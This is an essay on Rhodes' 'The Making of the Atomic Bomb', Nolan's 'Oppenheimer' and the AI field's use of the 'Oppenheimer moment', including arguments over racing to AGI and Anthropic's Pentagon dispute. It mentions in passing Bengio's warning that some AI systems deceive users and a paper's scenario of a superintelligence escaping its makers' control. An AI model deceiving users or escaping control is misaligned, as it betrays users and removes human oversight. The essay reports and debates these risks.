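# The Making of the Atomic Bomb and the "Oppenheimer moment" among AI researchers

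## The book, the film and the history they tell

In 1986 the American writer Richard Rhodes published *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of nuclear physics and the people who turned it into a weapon. In 2023 Christopher Nolan released *Oppenheimer*, a film about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Rhodes' book became common reading in artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, and the film gave researchers and commentators the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", for the point at which the makers of a powerful technology face their responsibility for it. Those who use the phrase disagree about what should follow. The comparison between AI and the bomb draws on events between 1933 and 1945, most of them inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the bombs with British and Canadian help.

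### From the chain reaction to the Einstein letter

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, was living in a London hotel without a job. Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, had just told an audience that anyone who expected useful energy from the atom was talking "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard. His biographer William Lanouette, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview*, says the idea of a chain reaction came to him at a traffic light on Southampton Row. A neutron, a particle with no electric charge, could enter a nucleus and break it. If the breaking nucleus gave off two neutrons, those could break two more nuclei, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would also need a critical mass, enough tightly packed material that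 neutrons hit other nuclei before they escaped. Szilard had read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, and he thought of weapons at once. He patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret.

Szilard did not know which element would work, and in December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty that the secrecy was pointless. On the same day, by Lanouette's account, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin, using neutrons to break its nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had taken refuge in Sweden, calculated with her nephew Otto Frisch how much energy the split released, and Frisch named it fission. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news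 to New York in January 1939. By spring, Szilard and others at Columbia University had found that fission releases extra neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter there, thought a chain reaction might become useful in twenty-five or fifty years. Szilard feared it could come much sooner, and that German physicists could work out everything he could.

In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard went to Long Island to explain the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction to his old friend Albert Einstein, who had not thought of it. They first planned to warn the Belgian royal family, since the Belgian Congo held the best uranium, but decided to write to President Franklin Roosevelt instead. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* of 2 August, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might prove too heavy for an aircraft. He made modest requests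 for a go-between with the physicists, a supply of ore and some money for experiments. He ended with thin evidence of German interest in uranium. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official belonged to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium work.

The war delayed the letter's delivery until October, when the economist Alexander Sachs presented it in person. In Lanouette's account, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted to be sure "the Germans don't blow us up". The President set up a committee, which promised the physicists six thousand dollars and then did little.

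Fear of a German bomb was the scientists' main motive, and for Szilard and his fellow refugees Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, working on the bomb was close to a duty. Some scientists had other reasons too. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany who worked on the bomb, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that refugees were prominent in the British work largely because local physicists were already busy with other war research. He also thought the challenge of the first chain reaction probably drew Fermi in. Gosling concludes that the Germans were little closer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the start. An Allied intelligence mission established their lack of progress only in 1944.

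### Los Alamos, and Bohr's attempt to prevent an arms race

Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to uranium-238. In Britain, Frisch and Peierls worked out that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would be much smaller than physicists had assumed. A reactor running on ordinary uranium offered a second route, because it turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. After the US Army took over in 1942, the Manhattan Project pursued both routes. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium, reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

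The Manhattan Project cost two billion dollars, almost one per cent of a year's national output, and had a workforce of more than 100,000, according to figures the computer scientist Boaz Barak gathers from Rhodes in *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (Windows on Theory, 2023). Much of the expense came from haste. The project's leaders had several possible methods and tried them all at once so that a failure would not delay the work.

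Bohr saw this enterprise only after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and he soon began thinking about what would come after the war. He set out his reasoning in memoranda that he later made public in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that the American and British lead could not last, because the materials would become easier to make and any large industrial nation could then produce them. Without an agreement, countries would prepare for an arms race in secret. Only inspection could prevent that, and no country would open its factories and laboratories to inspectors unless it gained security in return. So the United States and Britain should raise the matter with the Soviet Union, then an ally, before the bomb was finished, because a later approach would look like coercion. In a first conversation, the governments could discuss what each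 would concede without handing over a design, and the answers would give each side some measure of the other's sincerity.

Churchill received Bohr on 16 May 1944. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), which draws on British archives, describes a half-hour meeting in which Churchill kept breaking off to talk to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things. When Bohr asked whether he might write instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to have a letter, "but not about politics". Bohr said afterwards, "He scolded us like two schoolboys."

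Roosevelt was friendlier when he saw Bohr in August, but nothing came of the meeting. In September he and Churchill initialled a note, preserved as Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944; "tube alloys" was the British code name for the project). They rejected telling the world about the bomb, agreed that they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration", and ordered enquiries into Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr. In lectures that The New York Review of Books printed in the 1960s, he explained that Bohr had wanted to approach Stalin privately first and go public only if that went well. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have responded. Keeping the project secret from him achieved little in any case, since he had spies in it and had authorised a Soviet bomb project in 1942.

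The uranium bomb was simple enough that Los Alamos never tested it. The plutonium bomb needed a ring of explosives to crush its core inwards, and on 16 July 1945 the scientists tested this design in the New Mexico desert, in a test Oppenheimer had named Trinity. The explosion released energy equal to 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. According to the Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test*, the first reactions were surprise, joy and relief. The physicist Isidor Rabi passed round a bottle of whiskey and remembered Oppenheimer walking with a kind of strut. Darker remarks soon followed, but the best-known line, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", is one Oppenheimer later recalled thinking.

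American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan surrendered within days. According to Milam in *Book Review*, Rhodes estimates that 140,000 people died at Hiroshima and 70,000 at Nagasaki, with the death tolls rising to 200,000 and 140,000 over five years.

### "Blood on my hands"

On 25 October 1945 Oppenheimer went to see President Harry Truman, hoping for international control of atomic energy. The meeting has become the best-known scene in the film, and much of what people believe about it comes from retellings. The historian Bill Black traced these retellings in *Blood on Our Hands* (Contingent Magazine, 2023).

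The main evidence for Oppenheimer's exchange with Truman is two early records, both from Truman himself. In May 1946 he wrote to his Under-Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, about a "cry baby" scientist who had sat in his office wringing his hands and saying there was blood on them. That December he told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman, David Lilienthal, recorded it in his journal that night. In this version, Truman had replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. That could have been a rebuke or a clumsy attempt at comfort. A biographer who had interviewed Oppenheimer gave a milder version in 1968, in which Oppenheimer says "we have blood on our hands" and Truman tells him it will all come out in the wash.

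Acheson's account, in which Truman calls Oppenheimer a "damn fool" and never wants to see him again, dates from 1969. Acheson claimed to have been in the room, but the President's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson. The handkerchief that Truman supposedly offered Oppenheimer appears in neither of the 1946 records, and Black doubts that Truman offered one.

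Nolan uses the handkerchief. He also replaces Patterson with Secretary of State James Byrnes, has Oppenheimer overhear "crybaby", and has Truman tell him to his face that Hiroshima "isn't about you". That line reworks what Truman probably said to Acheson months later. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an investor's essay, ranks the dialogue among the film's most historically grounded. This is too generous, because although the meeting happened and the insult was written down, no record from the time shows open contempt in the room.

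Black does think Nolan captured Truman's annoyance that Oppenheimer, by taking the guilt for the bomb, was also taking the credit. The phrase "Oppenheimer moment" now evokes, in large part, the dispute over whether responsibility lies with those who build a weapon or those who decide to use it.

### Two books and two points of view

Nolan based the film on *American Prometheus* (2005), Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin's Pulitzer-winning biography of Oppenheimer, not on Rhodes's book. The biography traces Oppenheimer's rise and fall, through to 1954, when the government took away his security clearance, and the film does the same. It is mostly about his ambition, guilt and humiliation, and it does not show the bombed cities.

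Rhodes' book covers much more. It runs to 886 pages and won a Pulitzer Prize, the National Book Award and a National Book Critics Circle Award. Oppenheimer is one figure among dozens, and Rhodes gives nearly all of them a short portrait; Bohr's goes back to his grandfather. Rhodes describes the experiments in order, from the discovery of radioactivity onwards, and interleaves them with the gas attacks of the First World War, the Nazi persecution of the Jews and the firebombing of Dresden and Tokyo. Near the end he devotes many pages to the survivors of Hiroshima.

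Rhodes tells most of this through the physicists. The book opens with Szilard in London, and Peierls wrote in a 1987 review that "Leo Szilard is his hero". The book's conscience is Szilard, who raises the alarm, together with Bohr, who offers an answer that the statesmen failed to take up. Rhodes is gentle with the other physicists. In *Book review*, Reardon considers the book's most important sentence to be the one on page 645 where Rhodes writes that no one "should presume to judge these men".

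A scientist can easily feel at home in the book. The people who understand what is coming are researchers, eminent colleagues dismiss them, and officials are slow to act. An idea Szilard has at a traffic light leads, twelve years later, to the destruction of two cities. A reader who works on something powerful can choose a model: Szilard, who warned; Oppenheimer, who built; Bohr, who tried to negotiate; or Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos. The book's viewpoint encourages this self-identification, in which readers see themselves in a historical figure and take guidance from what he did.

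It also tends to overstate the scientists' role. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, conceded in an interview with the American Institute of Physics that historians of science have a "disciplinary bias" towards putting scientists at the centre. Most accounts present Bohr's mission, for example, as a nearly solitary crusade, but Hymans found that Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, had urged international control on Churchill two months before Bohr's half-hour meeting with him. Bohr's access depended on Anderson and other officials, who coached him, arranged his meetings and, once he became a liability, kept him in London until after the bomb had been dropped.

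### The argument for racing

The argument that started all this is that a weapon of enormous power may be possible and a dangerous rival may be working on it. If the rival alone had it, the result would be catastrophic, so we must build it first. Gosling attributes this reasoning to Roosevelt, who approved uranium research in October 1939 because he would not risk Hitler alone having such bombs.

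The argument for racing needs little evidence. Racing looks right whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the rival succeeds first if we hold back, *L* is the harm that would follow, and *C* is the total burden of the race. With Hitler as the rival, *L* seemed almost limitless, so even a small *p* was enough, and two scraps of news about mines and an institute could justify a programme. The argument is weakest in its estimate of *C*. If *C* includes only money and effort, the case for racing is overwhelming. Bohr objected that the winner would also have to live in the world the race had made, where a temporary lead might give way to a permanent danger for everyone.

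People who expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people) recognise the situation. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, an interview with Rhodes, describes the similarity as a "potentially apocalyptic technology within an uncertain arms-race situation". They too remember experts who dismissed the technology as moonshine, and they have had their own version of Szilard's dispute with Fermi over whether it was decades away. They also know that the basic ideas are public. Barak was struck by how many scientists in Germany, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain and the United States independently saw that a bomb was possible once fission was known. He expects AI to follow the same course, with each advance becoming cheaper until someone is bound to make it, and he doubts that a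 pause would matter much in the long run. For anyone who shares that view, holding back mainly affects who builds AGI first.

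## How the book and the film reached the AI laboratories

AI researchers were quoting Oppenheimer years before Christopher Nolan made a film about him, and at least one had stopped by the time it opened on 21 July 2023. The film brought the comparison to a mass audience. By then, Rhodes' book had already found readers in the field, apparently largely by word of mouth.

### Oppenheimer before the film

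Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, and people often call him its godfather. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Hinton at the end of a conference. Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070, and that he was not hopeful about it because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

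Khatchadourian was reminded of Oppenheimer, who testified at his 1954 security hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once they have succeeded. Oppenheimer was describing how the physicists had approached the atomic bomb, and the remark reads as an admission at least as much as a defence.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and told The New York Times that he used to paraphrase the line whenever people asked how he could work on something so dangerous. The reporter, Cade Metz, added that Hinton no longer said it. The interview appeared on 1 May, nearly twelve weeks before the film.

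Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, until he saw the systems that Google and OpenAI built in 2022. Part of him now regretted his life's work. He had dismissed the usual arguments in 2015, but Fortune (2023) quotes him from the same interview consoling himself with one of them, "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He also saw a practical difference from the bomb, in that nobody can tell whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. He said that Google had behaved responsibly and that he had left so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, so his departure was not quite the protest that some readers took it for.

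Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was much more comfortable with the comparison to Oppenheimer. Metz (2023), in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, recalls a dinner with him in the summer of 2019, days after Microsoft had agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI, which then had fewer than a hundred employees. In the full text, which the NZ Herald (2023) reprinted, Altman calls the Manhattan Project a "project on the scale of OpenAI — the level of ambition we aspire to". But he also worries aloud that AI might spread disinformation, destroy jobs or do far worse, and wonders whether he is doing something good or "really bad".

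At the same dinner, Altman paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible", and mentioned that he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday. He was probably paraphrasing a sentence that Rhodes uses as an epigraph, in which Oppenheimer says that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Oppenheimer was talking about discovery. Fission could be discovered whether or not anyone wanted a bomb, but a technology also needs people to pay for it and build it, and Altman had just spent months negotiating for the money. Metz published the exchange nearly four years later, in the spring of 2023, in a week when more than a thousand technology leaders and AI experts called for a pause, so the remark can be mistaken for a response to ChatGPT.

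New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) describes how Altman kept linking himself with Oppenheimer throughout a tour of 22 countries that began in May 2023. On the tour he argued for a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. The writer Jathan Sadowski told the magazine that this was cynical, because Altman could call for regulation knowing that no such agency would ever exist. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who evaluates safety procedures for drones and nuclear plants, objected that a safety regime has to start from a precise account of what a technology can do and how it can cause harm. Altman had offered only generalities. She wanted regulators to treat each use of AI separately, so that aviation rules, for example, would cover AI in aircraft. Her objection is more useful than Sadowski's because it applies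 even if Altman was sincere.

There is also some evidence from less senior employees. Kevin Roose of The New York Times spent time in 2023 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and reported shortly before the film opened that some employees compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, thinking of the moral choices that come with a technology that might alter history. Nolan's trailers had been running for months by then, so the film may already have influenced how they talked.

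### Nolan's "Oppenheimer moment"

Nolan brought the phrase to the public. On a panel in New York with the broadcaster Chuck Todd in July 2023, he said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment." He said they were looking to history to learn what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. He told NPR much the same in August.

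Nolan did not name any of these researchers, so the evidence that scientists were using the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" in the summer of 2023 is second-hand, and it comes from a director with a film to promote. Roose's reporting and the earlier remarks by Hinton and Altman make the claim believable, but they show only that people in the field compared themselves with Oppenheimer. It is unclear whether they used the phrase before Nolan did.

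Nolan's own concern was accountability. He complained on the panel that technology companies talk about algorithms to avoid responsibility for what their products do. In an interview with WIRED, he said the biggest danger was treating AI as godlike, because people would then excuse themselves from responsibility. For example, a general who believes that a targeting system knows best can blame it for a massacre, and so can the company that sold it to him. Nolan also doubted that AI could be regulated like nuclear weapons. He told the Guardian that inspectors can find a bomb programme because it takes an enormous industrial effort, and that he did not think the same was true of AI. Hinton had made almost the same point in May, and it is an argument against the agency that Altman was proposing.

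Some uses of Nolan's phrase do what he warned against. An executive who likens his product to the atomic bomb sounds burdened by responsibility, but he is also claiming that the product is hugely important. If he adds that technology happens because it is possible, he implies that he has little responsibility for building it.

### Altman after the film

On the weekend the film came out, Altman asked his Twitter followers whether he should see *Barbie* or *Oppenheimer*, and 83 per cent chose *Oppenheimer*. The next morning he said he had hoped the film "would inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", but it had "really missed the mark". He thought *The Social Network* had managed to inspire startup founders.

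New York Magazine found the complaint puzzling from someone who had compared himself with Oppenheimer for years and must have known how the story ended. A couple of tweets are too little evidence for a theory of Altman's character, but they do suggest that he valued the story's discovery and ambition, whereas Nolan's film is largely about what came afterwards. The film Altman wanted sounds rather like the first third of Rhodes' book. That August, he also told the magazine that he had a lot of sympathy for the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project, as the Manhattan Project had been.

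Altman made his best-known comparison two years later, on episode *#599* of the comedian Theo Von's podcast, released on 23 July 2025 (Von, 2025). Von had brought up warnings from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, that some AI systems deceive their users. Altman answered that there are moments when a group of scientists look at their creation and ask, "what have we done?" He said the most iconic example was the Manhattan Project's scientists watching the Trinity test, and that people working on AI had that feeling "in a very deep way". He said that what they had made might be great or bad. He expected it to be great but saw real risks, and admitted that one ought to be able to say more than that.

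This simplifies the history a little, since the doubts at Trinity came only after the celebrations. Some of the press coverage was less accurate. Windows Central reported that Altman had compared the development of GPT-5, OpenAI's forthcoming model, to the Manhattan Project and had said the model "feels very fast". The transcript supports neither claim. Altman's remark about Trinity was about AI as a whole, and his words about speed referred to the previous few months in general. He had talked about GPT-5 earlier in the conversation, when he recalled giving it a question that someone had emailed him and that he did not quite understand. The model answered it perfectly, and he felt "useless" beside it for a moment before getting on with his day.

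Right after the Trinity comparison, Altman offered Von what he called a less dramatic example, the transistor, which physicists invented a few years after the bomb. Engineers spent decades making transistors smaller and more efficient, until they were in every phone and microphone and nobody thought about them. He expected AI to go the same way, and later in the conversation he came back to the idea, describing AI as one more layer in a long build-up of human tools. He never returned to the bomb. Over the whole conversation he comes across as an optimist who finds the scale of AI unnerving, though the line about Trinity sounds like a confession when heard alone.

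### Who reads Rhodes

The book's reputation in AI also predates the film. In the interview *Richard Rhodes*, in 2023, before the film's release, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that his history had become "a cult classic in AI". Rhodes hadn't known this. Patel said that people working on AI had recommended the book to him because progress in their field reminded them of it.

Patel said that Rhodes begins with scattered scientific hints, and that AI researchers felt they had seen similar hints in their own field. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had proved able to learn almost any function, which Patel likened to Szilard noticing the chain reaction. Then came the scaling laws, the regularities by which language models improve as developers make them larger. Researchers could extend the curve and see something like human-level intelligence a couple of orders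 of magnitude further on. Patel guessed that they pictured themselves at about page 400, a little under halfway through the book, when the bomb has not yet been built.

In the summer of 2023 an article in WIRED called the book a "sacred text" for AI researchers, and one in The Atlantic called it a "holy text". These journalists' phrases are evidence that reporters kept hearing about the book, but not of how many people had read it. The film had also given editors a reason to commission articles on this subject.

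Boaz Barak's post on Windows on Theory is firmer evidence, but only of how one computer scientist responded to the book. Barak had heard great things about it and finally read it on holiday. He was impressed that the American government committed to the project largely on the basis of pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction. Officials trusted the scientists about the physics while spying on them because of their politics. He also noted that the Treasury lent the project some 15,000 tons of silver when there was not enough copper for one of the uranium plants.

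Barak wrote that AI differs from a bomb, which can only destroy, because AI can help a software company patch its weaknesses as well as help a hacker find them. He also disagreed, in effect, with the researchers Patel had been talking to. Several physicists estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 on paper, and they could roughly predict how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. AI forecasters can similarly predict the next round of benchmark scores, but not what those scores will mean for the world. If he is right, the scaling curve is a poorer guide than Szilard's arithmetic was, and nobody in AI can know which point in the book's story they have reached.

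Interest in the book picked up again after June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the long essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States government would take charge of an AGI project before the end of the decade. Readers who believed him had a practical reason to study the Manhattan Project, since they might soon be working on a similar project.

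This evidence doesn't include a count of readers, so it supports the conclusion that many people in the laboratories know the book, but not that most of them have read it. Nearly all of it comes from journalists, podcasters and people who liked the book enough to write about it, while those who gave up early have left little trace. It is also hard to separate the book's appeal to AI researchers from its appeal to everyone else. The book had long been famous, and Patel himself praised it as the best history of the Second World War he had ever read.

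The only firm number comes from Anthropic, where an employee book club ordered 100 copies of the book. Late in 2025, Rhodes and his wife travelled to downtown San Francisco so that he could speak to the club's members. Cory Weinberg, who visited Rhodes at home in Seattle for The Information and published his account in August 2026, calls the book "essential reading" at the company. The order does not show how many people finished the book, and Anthropic may be unusual. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the book among his favourites and identifies with Szilard, which gives employees a good reason to read it. Rhodes has never met Amodei and is much less alarmed about AI than many of his hosts.

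## What people conclude from the comparison

Dario Amodei and Richard Rhodes draw almost opposite lessons from the Manhattan Project. Amodei sees it as a reason for people who worry about AI to build it themselves, while Rhodes sees their worry as the same alarm that greets most new technologies. Others take the project as a warning against racing, or as evidence that governments should decide what happens to a weapon, whatever its makers think.

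### Careful people should build it first

In the Bloomberg Originals film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (June 2026), the journalist Emily Chang asks Amodei whether he sees parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. "The figure I most identified with was Leo Szilard," he replies. He does not think larger-than-life personalities will get anyone through the development of AI, and in some ways he sees Oppenheimer as "a failure case, as what should not happen". Many powerful people and institutions have interests in AI, he says, and it will end well only if there are "checks and balances everywhere".

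Szilard is a fitting model for someone who builds a technology and also warns about it. He saw the bomb's danger first as a reason to build it and later as a reason to restrain whoever had it. When the first reactor ran in December 1942, three years after the letter to Roosevelt, he told Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in human history. His biographer told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Szilard tried to curb the bomb's use after Germany surrendered. About seventy scientists signed his July 1945 petition, which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender.

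Amodei's sympathies are closer to Szilard's than his position is. Szilard never ran anything at the Manhattan Project, the army distrusted him, and his petition never reached Truman. Amodei runs a company worth about a trillion dollars and decides who may use its models. Szilard's failure is a good argument for checks and balances, but they would have to apply to people in Amodei's position too. Amodei accepts this, at least in principle. He told Chang that he was scared of companies having the technology and of governments having it, and that the law should require testing before a model is released.

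Amodei's case for building AI starts from his estimate that the chance of civilisational collapse is 10 to 25 per cent. He attributes the danger to the "very straightforward recipe" of the technology and to a world of many countries and many companies, in which new companies appear if anyone leaves a void. One firm's withdrawal would therefore change little. He compares Anthropic to an airline that is ten times safer than its competitors but cannot promise that its planes will never crash. When Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25 per cent chance of crashing, Amodei agreed that the figure was too high and said the goal was to bring it down. According to a published summary of the longer conversation, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it.

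Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". If one laboratory does something responsible, others may copy it out of admiration, as he says Anthropic and Google DeepMind do with each other's research. Less scrupulous competitors may follow because they would look bad otherwise. The company with the best models and the most revenue has the most influence, so on this view commercial success is part of the safety plan.

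His best example is Mythos, a model that found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. Amodei says this hurt the company enormously and that a firm without a lead could hardly have done the same. But he also says Mythos had "incredibly accelerated research within Anthropic". So withholding the model protected other people's software without slowing Anthropic's progress towards stronger models, and may even have widened its lead.

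d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, makes the obvious objection, that the company talks of averting an apocalypse while its stock market flotation and the speed of the technology bring one closer. The airline comparison doesn't answer this. A safe new airline does not make its competitors fly faster, and its crashes mostly kill people who chose to board. Amodei's answer has to be that the others would be going just as fast without him. That is close to Hinton's "normal excuse", with the important addition that Anthropic changes how its competitors behave. The addition could be true, but he has offered no estimate of how much Anthropic has speeded up the field to set against the good it has done.

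### The warning against racing

Haydn Belfield, who was studying existential risk at Cambridge, read Rhodes and came away worried about people like Szilard. In 2022 he compared Rhodes' history with *The Doomsday Machine*, the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy in the late 1950s at RAND, a research organisation close to the US Air Force. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. They pressed for a crash programme to close this "missile gap". In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

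Belfield thinks this mistake may have brought the missile build-up forward by about five years, and he regards the fear of a German bomb as an earlier case of the same mistake. In both cases, brilliant and well-meaning people sped up the arrival of a weapon they dreaded.

The familiarity of RAND's culture seems to have bothered Belfield most. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and his colleagues talked about nothing but the problem, and they believed they understood the danger better than generals or presidents did. He and another young analyst did not join the generous pension scheme because they didn't expect to live long enough to draw on it. Belfield had heard people who worked on AI risk say the same about their own pensions. He feared that such people would one day decide that an opponent, most likely China, had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of reaching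 AGI first, and would then campaign for a national sprint. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of national output, that would have cost about $84 billion a year.

He drew three lessons for them. They should make sure that the race exists. They should be careful when officials stress secrecy, because it can keep people from seeing evidence that would correct their mistake. And they should not give up their power as experts too easily, since a threat to resign can change what a project does.

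A critic could say Belfield picked two stories that fit. He replied that he had never offered them as typical, and only wanted to give people a reason to stop and ask whether they were in Ellsberg's situation. In an article he co-wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Belfield accepts that some sprints are justified and recommends vigorous intelligence-gathering, followed by "a sober assessment of that intelligence". This advice is sensible, but it is little help to someone who has checked and found that the rival is real.

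*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to advocates of a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It grants them two assumptions, that the first state to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. There is little reason to race without these assumptions, but the paper argues that they also make a race extremely dangerous, even for the likely winner.

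If ASI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional strikes on data centres. The project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would be hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. This leaves the United States with a dilemma. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up, but stopping them gives it more reason to attack. A rival that thinks it can win might not attack, but then the race is close and neither side has a lead that would let it slow down for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this argument to Taiwan, saying an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

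Even if the Americans finish first, a system that could overwhelm the world's armies could also overwhelm its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have improved very fast, because otherwise rivals would have caught up, and that would leave little time to work out how to control it. If its makers did keep control, a few officials or executives would hold decisive power over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think a race fought for liberal democracy could easily end it in the United States.

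Katzke and Futerman's argument does not depend on governments being selfless. When colleagues wondered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman don't think states will reason like that, and they describe a case where racing is rational. In it, a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its ASI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If the government regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it has reason to build ASI first.

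They believe the real situation is more hopeful because it is a trust dilemma, in which a state does best by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In their illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap these last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) A state in this position races only because it expects the other to race.

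How much trust restraint requires depends on the payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when 10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above one in nine, which is an easy condition to meet. But the figures are only illustrative, and someone who expects the loser to live under a foreign power's complete dominance would give holding back alone a payoff much worse than 0. If that payoff is −100, *q* has to be above about 93 per cent. Most of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want a treaty is about that payoff and how far inspection could raise *q*.

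Katzke and Futerman expect inspection to work, because an ASI project would look different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because Mythos came from a company that sells AI to businesses, and the same model finds security flaws and speeds up research. Inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory was using its computers for, which is harder than finding a uranium plant. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues nevertheless make a further case for restraint in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), arguing that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

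Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, wanted a narrower agreement. At a conference in Vienna in April 2024, he said that this was the Oppenheimer moment of his generation. He was talking about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, and he wanted international rules to keep people in control of who lives and who dies. He saw it as governments' last chance to act before the weapons spread. His proposal doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence, but it would not restrict the race to build more capable AI.

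### The state must decide

Four days after Nolan's film opened, Alex Karp used the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" to argue for building AI weapons. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. In "Our Oppenheimer Moment", an essay for The New York Times, he wrote that the United States should not hold back from making military AI, because its adversaries would not pause to debate the merits. He complained that the engineers best able to build these systems were reluctant to work for the military that protected them. He also wanted safeguards to keep the machines subordinate to their human operators. Palantir stood to profit if the government took his advice, although Karp had been making a similar case for years.

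By 2026, reluctance to work with the military was no longer the main problem. Anthropic had worked with Palantir since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Bloomberg Originals, American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Weeks later, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the model without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, the bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department set a deadline in late February and then banned the company, and the dispute went to court. President Trump and his Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, denounced Anthropic.

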